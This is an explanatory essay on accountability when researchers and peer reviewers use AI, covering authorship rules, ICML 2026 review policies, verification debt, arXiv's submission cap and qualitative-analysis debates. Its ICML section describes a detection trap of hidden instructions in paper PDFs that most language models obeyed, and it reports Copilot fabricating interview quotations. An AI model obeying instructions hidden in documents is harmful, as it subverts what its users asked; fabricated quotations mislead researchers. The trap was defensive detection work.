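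The case for human review is more convincing when somebody contests the decision. An official reviewing 60 cases a day has little information beyond the system's recommendation. A person who appeals supplies new evidence and gives the official a specific question to answer. Williams, for example, could point out that he did not look like the man in the photograph. Human review after a complaint may therefore work even where routine approval doesn't, provided the complaint comes before the harm is done.

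### Why an AI system cannot be an author

The rules of research publishing follow reasoning similar to the AI Act's, although the field has no equivalent law. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, took the same position as ICMJE, that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. COPE added that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The journals *Nature* and *Science* also refuse to list AI systems as authors.

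This fits Bovens's definition of accountability, since a journal can question a researcher and retract the paper but cannot make an AI system face consequences. One objection is that journals already list authors who died before publication, and large teams include people who could not explain each other's work. The usual reply is that living co-authors take responsibility for a dead author's work, and ICMJE expects every author to know which colleague is responsible for which part. But if an AI system did all the reading for a paper, no colleague is responsible for the reading. One of the human authors has to take responsibility for it, which means knowing enough about the forty papers to defend what the article says about them.

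A few people have tested the rule. Some early users of ChatGPT listed it as a co-author, including on a 2023 editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice*, which the journal later corrected to remove it. Agents4Science, an online conference that researchers at Stanford organised in October 2025, went further. It required an AI system as first author of every paper, used AI systems as reviewers, and asked the human co-authors to describe how much of each stage the AI had done. As an experiment this was useful, because it let people report openly what they might have hidden elsewhere. It did not make the AI systems accountable. If a reader finds an error in one of those papers, only the human co-authors can be made to respond. (Who deserves the credit for AI-generated results, such as recent mathematical proofs, is a separate dispute.)

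Most rules combine this ban with a requirement to disclose AI use. COPE asks authors to state which tool they used and how. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for the model's output.

The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research, first issued in 2024, recommend that researchers disclose only "substantial" use. Basic help with writing does not count, but reviewing literature and developing hypotheses can, so the researcher with the forty papers would probably have to disclose both parts of the request. The guidelines also advise against substantial use of generative AI in peer review. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has not accepted grant applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants'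 original ideas, and has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year.

Disclosing the use of AI helps readers decide where to look for mistakes. But from a sentence such as "we used an AI system to summarise the literature", readers can't tell how many of the summaries the researcher checked, if any.

### Two rules for reviewers at ICML 2026

The most informative case so far concerns reviewers rather than authors. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is one of the largest conferences in the field and received 24,661 papers in 2026. Its organisers had banned reviewers from using language models the year before. For 2026 they set up two policies:

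- Policy A, the conservative policy, banned language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from incidental use in web search or spelling and grammar checkers.
- Policy B, the permissive policy, let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. It banned "delegation of judgement and critique", such as asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review, or questions for the authors.

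Under both policies, reviewers were fully responsible for everything in their reviews. Even under Policy B, they could not ask a model to summarise the paper. ICML suggested that they read the paper themselves and ask a model about background concepts. It suggested that they then write their summary, judgement and reasons without the model, and return to it only to polish the result. Chan recommends a similar division of labour for research students.

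Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that two small surveys of past reviewers showed a divided community. In the survey closest to the final policies, about 40 per cent of the 74 respondents strongly preferred a ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred permission. About half said they would insist on a ban for their own papers. So authors could require Policy A, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they were willing to follow either.

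Agarwal and colleagues admitted in advance that parts of Policy B were "not realistically enforceable", and they knew that permitting polishing would rule out some detection tools. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty by running five detectors on 50,156 reviews, some written by people before ChatGPT existed and others generated or polished by language models. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 98.3 per cent of fully AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. But it labelled as AI-generated 3.1 per cent of the human reviews that a model had only polished. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, all of them polished, a 3 per cent error rate would produce about 2,250 false accusations.

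For Policy A, the organisers instead set a trap, described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and copied its answer, the phrases would probably appear in the review. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was commenting on it. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

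The ICML organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people who had used a model in more than half of their reviews. Researchers who submit a paper to ICML must nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this rule. In March 2026 the organisers rejected 497 papers linked to those 398 people, about 2 per cent of all submissions, without considering the papers' merit.

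The penalty held reviewers accountable, but it also affected people who had done nothing wrong. A co-author of a rejected paper usually didn't know what the reviewer was doing and had no authority to stop it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that the conference could reject every paper written or co-written by a reviewer who neglected their duties, including by breaking the policy on language models. The warning makes the penalty more defensible, and sharing the risk may encourage co-authors to nominate reliable people, but co-authors still had to answer for reviews they couldn't see.

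### What the trap could not detect

The hidden phrases are excellent evidence that a reviewer gave the paper to a language model, but much weaker evidence about accountability. Agarwal and colleagues make no judgement about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A reviewer who had read the paper closely and asked a model to tidy the draft with the PDF attached could be flagged, just like someone who had read nothing. A reviewer who asked a model for objections and rewrote them by hand would not be flagged. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to circumvent and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

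Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, later found signs of far more use than the trap had caught. They surveyed ICML's reviewers anonymously after the conference's decisions and ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. Their estimates for the ban are not measures of the same thing, but they point in one direction:

| Method | Result under the ban | Main weakness |
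|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews flagged | Misses anyone who rewrites the output or avoids the hidden text |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of 732 reviewers admitted using a language model | Few reviewers answered, and the survey excluded those already caught |
| Pangram on a sample | About 48% of reviews not classified as human-written | Cannot show what the reviewer used AI for |

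The first two rows differ partly because one counts reviews and the other counts reviewers. But the organisers caught only 506 people, fewer than 5 per cent of the reviewers under Policy A, so they probably missed most of those who broke the rule. Pangram's figure is harder to interpret. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram did not mistake human reviews for AI ones, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 48 per cent. However, the human reviews they tested dated from 2017 or earlier and may have been in Pangram's training data.

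Policy B did not solve the problem either. Of 425 reviewers under it, 36.5 per cent reported at least one use that the policy explicitly banned, such as asking a model to identify strengths and weaknesses. Others used a model in ways the policy had not mentioned, including the 40.7 per cent who used one to check whether the paper was technically correct. That could mean anything from confirming a line of algebra to asking whether the main result was true. Reviewers who admitted doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they had been unsure what was allowed.

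ICML policed its reviewers' judgement closely but wrote no guidance on language models for its area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used a language model. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked it to synthesise the reviewers' opinions.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the choice of policy affected the papers. Of the papers whose authors permitted Policy B, the organisers had moved a random 10 per cent to Policy A. The acceptance rates were 27.0 per cent for the papers they moved and 26.5 per cent for the rest, and the average scores were nearly identical. Reviews were about 7 per cent longer under Policy B. Since many reviewers ignored their policy, and some reviewers of the Policy B papers were themselves under Policy A, this comparison is weak evidence of how language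 models affect reviews. But it provides no evidence that the ban noticeably changed decisions. The ban therefore needs another justification, such as the promise to authors that a person would judge their work.

The survey has some direct evidence on whether anyone owned the judgements. Of 654 reviewers who had used a language model, 82.6 per cent said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. The other 17.4 per cent, about 114 people, did not say this. One reviewer admitted to not feeling like the complete owner of the review. These are the unowned judgements that Ye describes, and the true share may be higher, because people dislike admitting such things and ICML's most highly rated reviewers were over-represented in the survey. However, Kim and colleagues did not ask the same question of reviewers who had worked without AI, some of whom have surely also made objections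 they could not defend.

### Asking who can defend a judgement

Ye would keep some rules about AI use but base accountability on the judgements themselves. An institution would name the judgements that somebody has to own. The owner must be able to give the reasons for the judgement, agree with it, answer anyone who disputes it and correct it if it proves wrong. In peer review, the named judgements might be whether the paper's ideas are new, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it. Ye calls these points "judgment ownership checkpoints" and argues that they would not require a record of every prompt.

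For the forty papers, a laboratory might choose three decisions to check: which studies belong together, how much weight each trial gets, and whether the evidence justifies the hypothesis. Before submitting the article, the researcher would explain each decision to a colleague who could ask questions. If the researcher couldn't explain why the rural trial counted for so little, they would delay submission. This might take an hour, compared with nearly seven for reviewing all 200 choices of interpretation. Many small choices would remain unexamined, and the outstanding checks could build up as verification debt.

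The proposal has a clear advantage over ICML's trap because it tests what matters to the institution. It also allows for the fact that people often can't tell where an idea came from. Under Ye's standard, a reviewer can use a model's criticism if they have assessed it independently, agree with it and can defend it. Several of ICML's respondents took a similar view, though others thought the analysis had to come from the reviewer.

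Origin does matter in one respect that Ye doesn't discuss. Suppose three reviewers ask the same model for a paper's weaknesses, and each gets the answer that the sample is too small. All three check the claim, agree and can defend it. The area chair gives the objection great weight because three reviewers seem to have raised it independently, although they all got it from one model. They may also have missed the same flaw because it wasn't in the model's answers. ICML's ban on asking for strengths and weaknesses protects against this, but checkpoints alone do not. Journals that want independent opinions therefore have a reason to keep a rule about when reviewers may consult a model, even if they can't fully enforce it.

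A written explanation would also be easy to fake, since a reviewer who asked a model for an objection can ask it for a defence as well. Live questions are harder to prepare for, but ICML had about 90,000 reviews, and questioning the reviewer for ten minutes about each one would take area chairs 15,000 hours. Checking a random 2 per cent would take 300 hours, and reviewers would still know that they might be questioned. Ye does not report any trial of checkpoints, so it is unknown whether they would change how carefully people read.

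Ye's other main proposal is to protect people who disclose AI use honestly. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used generative AI for drafting, summarising and translation but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. When everyone hides their methods, an organisation can't tell which uses are harmless. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest a form on which reviewers could describe how they used a model, for instance to help verify a particular theorem.

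Protecting reviewers who disclose AI use is difficult to combine with a ban, because they could break the rule and then report it to avoid a penalty. Without protection, they will keep quiet, as most of the reviewers who later admitted using a model under Policy A presumably did. A reasonable compromise would protect people who disclose a use in a grey area, such as checking technical correctness, but still penalise false statements and judgements that the person cannot defend. Many of the survey's respondents wanted something close to this, with conferences holding reviewers accountable for the reviews they sign instead of policing how they wrote them.

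Conferences could also supply the AI system themselves. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers to work on each paper without assistance, with a language model built into the reviewing site, or with the same kind of model and more structured guidance. Reviewers would have less reason to hide their use of an approved tool, and with their consent the conference could study what they asked it, although they could still use another chatbot outside the site.

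## How do researchers keep track of what they have checked?

A conference that gives its reviewers a language model can record what they ask it, but the log won't show which answers they checked. Researchers have the same problem with their own work. Someone who has spent a week on forty papers with an AI system may not remember which summaries they compared with the originals, and a colleague can't tell.

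### Fifteen researchers thinking aloud

The think-aloud study by Gautam and colleagues gives a close view of how people check AI output as they go. Each of the 15 researchers worked for 60 to 90 minutes over Zoom, starting from a paper close to their own field. They had five tasks:

- explore a topic with whichever AI tool they preferred
- use Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations and similarity, to pick out two to four lines of research and outline a literature review
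- follow one of those lines in Elicit, which uses language models to search and summarise papers, and propose research questions
- judge Elicit's summaries or outlines and improve them where necessary
- discuss how the tools might fit into their own projects

Seven participants were bothered by the tools' confident tone. One had given up on AI tools after repeatedly getting confident answers that had little to do with the question. An associate professor worried that students new to a field would not recognise such answers.

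Nine participants could not trace where the content came from or why the tool had chosen it. One did not know how many databases a tool searched, so could not report its coverage in a study. Another could not work out why the tool had added certain papers. Without this information, a researcher can't tell whether a missing paper was left out on purpose or by accident.

Eleven participants had to re-establish their trust by checking again, because it did not build up steadily with use. A neuroscience student had caught ChatGPT inventing a citation and had also seen it cite a real paper that was unrelated to the point. The second kind of error takes longer to catch because the researcher has to read the paper, whereas checking that a paper exists takes seconds.

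All 15 researchers found ways to cope with the missing information about sources. They trusted papers by authors they knew, and otherwise looked at citation counts, methods and where a paper was published. Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, often several times. Some wrote long, restrictive prompts, and ten used AI only for supporting tasks such as taking notes and summarising.

Some of these workarounds are weak. Knowing the author helps a researcher judge whether a paper is good, but a tool can misreport a leading scientist's trial as easily as anyone else's. One participant asked the system for its reasoning, which only produces more output from the same system. Researchers could probably have avoided some of the repeated checking by noting which citations they had already confirmed.

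The extra mental work that Gautam and colleagues describe is plausible, but their study can't show the tools' net effect. Participants also said the tools helped them find relevant papers faster, and the study did not compare their work with and without the tools. It also did not measure whether their checks caught errors. Eleven of the 15 participants were doctoral students, mostly advanced, and many had learned to do research before AI tools were common. Newer students may check less well.

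*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggests that individual scientists who program with AI also mostly have to devise and carry out their own checks. Several respondents ran a small sample of data through the generated code to inspect the output directly. The study proposes that programming tools display whether the code has run, whether anyone has compared its output with known values, and whether anyone has consulted an independent reference. This would help users separate evidence from a feeling that the output looks right.

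### When an unchecked claim becomes a debt

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) explain in *Managing Verification Debt* why checks pile up. AI systems generate material faster than experts can evaluate it, and evaluation also takes knowledge and attention that the researcher may not have. The length of an output is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. One sentence may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar research may be easy to assess.

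Verification debt arises only when someone uses an unchecked contribution in a later claim or decision. Delaying the check does no harm by itself. The hypothesis about long journeys creates no debt while it stays in a list of ideas marked as unchecked, but once the researcher designs a study around it, the check is overdue. The hypothesis may still be true, but the researcher doesn't yet have adequate grounds for relying on it.

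This definition makes the task more manageable. Of the 200 choices of interpretation in the forty summaries, the researcher needs to check only those that the conclusion depends on. The comparison with money is imperfect, because a borrower normally knows that a loan exists, but a researcher may not notice that a summary contains an assumption and so can't plan to check it.

To make the debt visible, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a map of the project, which they call a topology. It contains six kinds of item: questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Arrows show how the items relate, such as whether a source supports or contradicts a claim, or which assumption underpins it. Each item shows whether a person or an AI system contributed it, and when someone added, checked or revised it. Critical items also include the name of the person who has to review them.

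The map includes decision gates, where work stops until someone has checked the items it depends on. The accountable person can also let the work continue by explicitly accepting that some items remain unchecked.

The map shows where an item came from separately from the evidence for it, because a researcher's claim may be wrong and an AI system's claim may become reliable after an independent check. A paper attached to a claim counts as support only after someone has read it and found the evidence there.

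### A chain with one test missing

Celik and Al-Hashimi's simplest example is a chain. A question prompts a claim from the researcher, which rests on an assumption from the AI system. Both the claim and the assumption have passed their checks. The researcher's claim leads to a second claim, from the AI system. The researcher has planned a test of this second claim but hasn't run it, so the gate stays closed and the researcher cannot adopt the outcome.

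The table fills in this chain with invented details about school hours.

| Item | Content | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do later school starts improve marks? | Researcher | Open |
| Sleep claim | Later starts raise marks because pupils sleep longer | Researcher | Checked |
| Bedtime assumption | Pupils don't go to bed later when school starts later | AI system | Checked |
| Journey claim | Pupils who travel a long way gain most, because they get up earliest | AI system | Unchecked |
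| Test | Compare long and short journeys in the trials that recorded travel time | Researcher | Scheduled |
| Outcome, behind the gate | The journey claim deserves a year's work | None yet | Not adopted |

If the researcher starts recruiting schools before running the test, the missing check on the journey claim becomes verification debt. If the test then shows that pupils with long journeys gain no more than the others, the journey claim and the outcome go back for review, along with anything else built on them, such as a grant application. The bedtime assumption could also fail after passing a check. If a new study finds that pupils do stay up later, the researcher has to reopen the sleep claim, the journey claim and the outcome.

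Celik and Al-Hashimi describe corrections moving forwards from a failed item to whatever depends on it. Researchers sometimes also have to look backwards, at the claims it was based on. The journey claim is partly a prediction from the sleep claim, since if extra sleep raises marks, pupils who get up earliest should probably gain most. If the journey claim fails its test, that is some evidence against the sleep claim too. But pupils with long journeys may go to bed earlier, in which case the sleep claim could still be true. The researcher can use the map to find which claims might be wrong, but has to judge which to give up.

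Real projects are usually more complicated. One assumption may support several claims, and researchers who revise it must review all of those claims again. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn about rings of claims that support each other. For example, an AI system might use the sleep claim to interpret an unclear trial as showing a benefit, and the researcher might then count that trial as evidence for the sleep claim. Agreement among several agents is similarly weak evidence if they all used the same sources.

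### Chan's records for lone researchers

Chan wrote the SHAPR framework for research students who develop software alone and so have no colleague to remember why they made a decision. It adapts action design research, a method in which researchers build something, put it to use and evaluate it in repeated cycles. The original method assumed an organisation with several people in different roles. Chan asks one person to take five roles in turn and to be explicit about which one they are in.

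The table applies Chan's roles to a program the researcher might write to combine the results of the trials on school hours. It pairs each role with the records that seem most relevant.

| Role | What the researcher does | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framer | Decides that the program should estimate the effect on marks | Planning notes |
| System designer | Chooses how to combine trials of different sizes | Design sketches and notes |
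| Developer | Writes code, or accepts it from the AI system | Code, configuration files, prompts and replies |
| Evaluator | Tests the program and asks whether it serves the research question | Test records and evaluation notes |
| Reflective analyst | Works out what the project has taught them and how AI influenced it | Journal |

Chan also asks for a version history, so the researcher can trace how the program changed. Suppose the AI system writes code that drops every trial reporting attendance but not marks, and the program passes all its tests. With these records, the researcher can later find when that rule appeared, which prompt led to it and whether anyone gave a reason.

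The governance is deliberately light. At "reflective checkpoints" within and between cycles, the researcher pauses to review what has changed, consider how the AI system influenced it, and ask whether the work still serves the research aims. The work can continue without approval, whereas Celik and Al-Hashimi's gates block it until someone does the checking or accepts the debt.

Chan's records preserve the history of a project well, but none of them lists what remains unchecked. A student could keep all of them and still not notice that the main result depends on the rule about attendance.

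Separating the roles may help a student see that passing the tests is different from answering the research question. But the person who accepted the code also evaluates it, probably with the same blind spots. Celik and Al-Hashimi's version for doctoral training adds a supervisor. The student drafts a summary of the literature, compares it with one from an AI system, and then defends the treatment of sources and an important assumption to the supervisor. Examiners could later use the map to ask how a conclusion would change if one of the items behind it changed.

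Both proposals are conceptual and untested. Chan assessed SHAPR by reflecting on whether it is coherent and fits with action design research, and reports no project that has used it. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe their proposal as a set of testable propositions. They want trials that compare it with ordinary AI-assisted work on how many errors people catch, how well they decide, whether they can explain the work without AI, and how long the record-keeping takes.

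### Is the record worth keeping?

Until someone runs those trials, a rough calculation can show what the answer depends on. Suppose the researcher spends one minute per summary noting its main assumptions, or 40 minutes in all. Attendance later turns out to be a poor guide to marks, which affects 15 of the summaries. With the notes, the researcher can reopen just those 15 papers, at ten minutes each, instead of going through all 40.

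The notes then save 250 minutes, so they are worth 40 minutes of work if the chance of needing such a correction is above 16 per cent. Recording all 200 choices of interpretation at half a minute each would take 100 minutes, which would be worthwhile for the same saving only if the chance were above 40 per cent. So it probably makes sense to record the assumptions that many summaries share and leave out most of the rest. The calculation doesn't include the value of being able to answer a reader's question a year later, which is a reason to keep more.

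Chan treats prompts and replies as research evidence. Celik and Al-Hashimi would not make researchers disclose every prompt, but they want the map to include enough for another researcher to examine the basis of the main conclusions. Their standard seems better for published work, because a prompt helps explain how a summary was produced but doesn't show whether it is right. Storing prompts privately takes little effort if the software does it automatically.

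Records can also mislead. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that a polished diagram may make a weak argument seem authoritative, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. Someone could skim forty summaries and mark them all as checked. Accepting the remaining debt at a gate could become as automatic as approving a coding agent's permission prompts. A record would mean more if reviewers had to write down what they compared, such as the number of pupils and the main result in the paper's own results table, instead of just ticking a box.

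### Can AI do the checking?

Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI agents could draw up the map from a researcher's conversations, link claims to sources, and flag what needs reopening after a revision. But they insist that this automation "cannot confer verification", and that people must correct the map, decide what counts as verified, and control the gates.

They are right about the gates, but their rule seems too strict for some of the checks. *Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks* (2026) describes a project in which a single detailed prompt led to the code, the figures and the manuscript. The project compares each of its cases with one of four standards:

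- an exact solution
- a manufactured solution, for which one chooses an answer, constructs a problem that has it, and sees whether the program recovers it
- a convergence study, which repeats the calculation in finer steps to see whether the result settles
- an independent calculation

Scientific judgement is needed to choose standards that would expose a mistake. The checks themselves don't require it, and the paper does not claim that the AI system has it.

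With the forty papers, software could confirm that the rural trial had sixty pupils by comparing the summary with the paper. It could not confirm in the same way that attendance belongs with marks, because there is no established answer to compare with. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, makes a similar distinction between checking whether work is correct and checking whether it contributes anything. It recommends using an AI critic at every relevant stage of a project and having it examine the raw logs and data, not the summary files. This is sensible because a critic can't identify a summary's errors by reading only the summary.

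A researcher who relies on an automatic checker is also accountable for the checker. One way to test it is to plant mistakes in some of the summaries and count how many it finds. Ten planted mistakes would be too few, because a checker that found all ten could still be missing about one mistake in four (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). If it found all of thirty planted mistakes, that upper limit would fall to about one in ten.

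Mathematicians have gone furthest in handing checking over to software. Celik and Al-Hashimi discuss OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal verification can establish that a proof is valid for the statement someone has encoded. People still have to judge whether that statement represents the problem mathematicians meant, and what the result adds to their understanding. Here, people can let software check every step and still make these judgements themselves, as long as somebody understands exactly what the check establishes.

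Even then, people can fall behind on checking. Mathematicians were still working through the long Navier–Stokes manuscript a month later, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts across 372 families of problems. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some entries.

### Forty thousand papers a month

arXiv, the largest preprint server, faces the same pressure. Researchers post papers there without waiting for peer review, and volunteer moderators screen each submission for basic standards and relevance. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10 per cent a year over the first eight years and about 40 per cent a year over the last two. The September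 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could produce independent papers, so moderators only had to restrict the few who were well above it. In its announcement, arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI tools and improves its own moderation.

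arXiv allows AI use if authors disclose it and the work meets its standards, but says many submissions fall short, including "thin papers of narrow scope". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the news site 404 Media that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). Gault reports that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. In Celik and Al-Hashimi's terms, authors who submit unchecked work pass their verification debt on to people who know less about the work and have less time.

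In October, the cap's first month, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), about 4 per cent more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the cap may still have stopped the heaviest submitters. Groups can also avoid the cap easily, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

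Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties how much science enters the record to moderators' time rather than to how much science is being done. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. Avasthi argues that researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

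The objection is a fair criticism of the cap. A researcher with three carefully checked papers has to hold one back, while someone with two unchecked papers does not. But someone who produces a paper every week also has to check one every week. Avasthi assumes that people can judge results as fast as they now get them, which Celik and Al-Hashimi doubt.

Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest attaching a compact map to selected manuscripts, so that reviewers can go straight to the claims that matter most. Even if arXiv's moderators spent only one extra minute on a map for each of September's submissions, it would take them more than 670 hours. arXiv could instead ask for maps only from authors who want to exceed the cap, and question a few of them about what they had checked.

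## Can interpretation be shared with an AI system?

Most of the work in qualitative research involves questions of judgement that software cannot settle. Researchers who study interviews, field notes or documents have to decide what people meant and what the material shows as a whole, and in some traditions the researcher's own interpretation is part of the method.

Suppose the researcher interviews sixty pupils whose school now starts later, and one of them says:

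> "I used to get the ten to seven bus. Now everyone says I must love the lie-in. But Mum leaves at eight, so I get my brother up and walk him to school first. I don't mind. I just used to be the first one in, and now I'm always late."

### Two ways to read an interview

Coding means attaching short labels to passages. With a fixed codebook, the team first defines the labels, such as sleep, travel, family duties and lateness. One coder labels this passage travel, family duties and lateness. Another labels it sleep, family duties and lateness. They share two of the four labels they used, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. They disagree about whether a lie-in that never happened counts as sleep, but they can settle that with a rule. Agreement then shows how consistently the coders apply the rules, though they may both make the same mistake.

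In reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the researcher reads the material repeatedly, builds themes from it without a fixed codebook, and examines how their own background shapes those themes. Someone who looked after younger siblings might pause at a pupil's "I don't mind" in an interview and develop the theme that the extra time went to the family, not the pupil. A former teacher might notice that the pupil was proud of being first and has lost that reputation. The interview supports both readings, but it would not support the reading that the pupil enjoys sleeping longer, so some interpretations are still wrong.

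Braun and Clarke, quoted in Glessmer (2026), treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource and "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". A low agreement score between the two researchers would therefore not count against either of them. Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, use the established terms "small-q" for research that aims for objectivity and consensus, and "Big-Q" for research that uses subjectivity. They criticise studies that test AI on reflexive analysis by measuring its agreement with people, because that measure is incompatible with the method.

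### The open letter

Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two colleagues (2025) wrote the letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* on behalf of 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries. In the letter, which appeared online on 31 December 2025, they argue that reflexive approaches need "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so generative AI does not fit the method's assumptions.

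Karhu and colleagues summarise three reasons. First, a model generates text from statistical patterns, so it cannot make meaning or be reflexive. Second, qualitative research is a human practice, which people carry out with or about other people to understand them. Third, the large AI companies harm the environment and exploit workers in the Global South.

The claim about meaning is the hardest to settle, but the case for refusal may not depend on it. Even if a model understood the pupil perfectly, the researcher would still have to explain how the analyst's position shaped the reading. Karhu and colleagues point out that this is very difficult for an AI system, because the researcher would need to know what it was trained on and how that affects its interpretations. A colleague who suggests the theme of lost reputation can explain what in their own experience made them notice it. An AI system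 can also produce an explanation, but it has no such experience to draw on.

The letter covers only reflexive approaches, for which it calls generative AI "inappropriate in all phases". It accepts that researchers can automate word-counting methods such as content analysis. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) reject generative AI for qualitative research generally, citing poor documentation, commercial secrecy and the tendency to produce errors. Better documented and more accurate models would weaken these objections, but not those of Jowsey and colleagues.

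### The replies

The same journal, *Qualitative Inquiry*, published at least four replies between February and June 2026, beginning with *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) worry that total rejection would stop methods from developing. In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object that generative AI is many models rather than one method, and that scholars can inspect and configure some of them.

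Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but does not think they justify a categorical ban. Greenhalgh would ask who has authority over the findings and distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. This seems the most useful reply. If the method needs a positioned researcher, an AI system cannot take the researcher's place, but that doesn't rule out using one to find every pupil who mentions a brother or sister. Defenders of the letter could answer that choosing which passages matter is already analysis, and they would be right if the researcher read only the passages the system found.

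Others make a positive case for AI as a second reader. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, describes a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions in which the AI system agreed with expert analysts 96 per cent of the time. In one disagreement, the system counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument. The analysts had dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh concludes that AI can provoke reflexivity without having any. The example is a good one, though Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research. A human colleague might have raised the same doubt, but it would be harder to find one to read all 371 transcripts, which by the study's estimate would take two research assistants most of an academic year.

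AI systems can also suggest alternative interpretations. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) compared AI analyses with a published human analysis that had 12 themes. Claude's analysis covered seven of them, Gemini's five and GPT's none. Yet each model proposed one new theme that the original researchers judged insightful. This suggests that the models would have been poor replacements for the researchers but could occasionally have helped them.

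The dispute is partly about what the systems can do. In an earlier test, Jowsey and colleagues gave Microsoft's Copilot whole sets of interviews and asked it in one prompt to carry out every phase of a thematic analysis. One dataset covered parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who support them. Seven of the eight quotations Copilot returned for it were fabricated, and it offered no themes about the practitioners. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, repeated the analysis with GPT-4o, one interview and one step at a time, and produced eight themes for parents and six for practitioners, several of which resembled the published ones.

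De Paoli shows that the failure was due in large part to how the researchers used the system. It is less clear whether the new themes are good. Braun and Clarke warn against themes that only summarise a topic, and suggest asking whether the researcher could have written the theme before seeing the data. A researcher probably could have written "Emotional Challenges in Parenting", which GPT-4o proposed for both groups, without seeing the data.

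### Three comparisons with human analysts

AI systems do best where the codebook settles most of the interpretation in advance. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 model configurations on 150 synthetic refugee statements about unmet needs. Each model chose the main need in a statement from nine categories. The researchers compared these choices with the judgement of two experienced coders, whose disagreements were settled by a lead researcher.

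The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The two human coders disagreed on 5.3 per cent of the statements, compared with about 85 per cent expected by chance, so their alpha was 0.94. Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliability, and the best reached 0.92.

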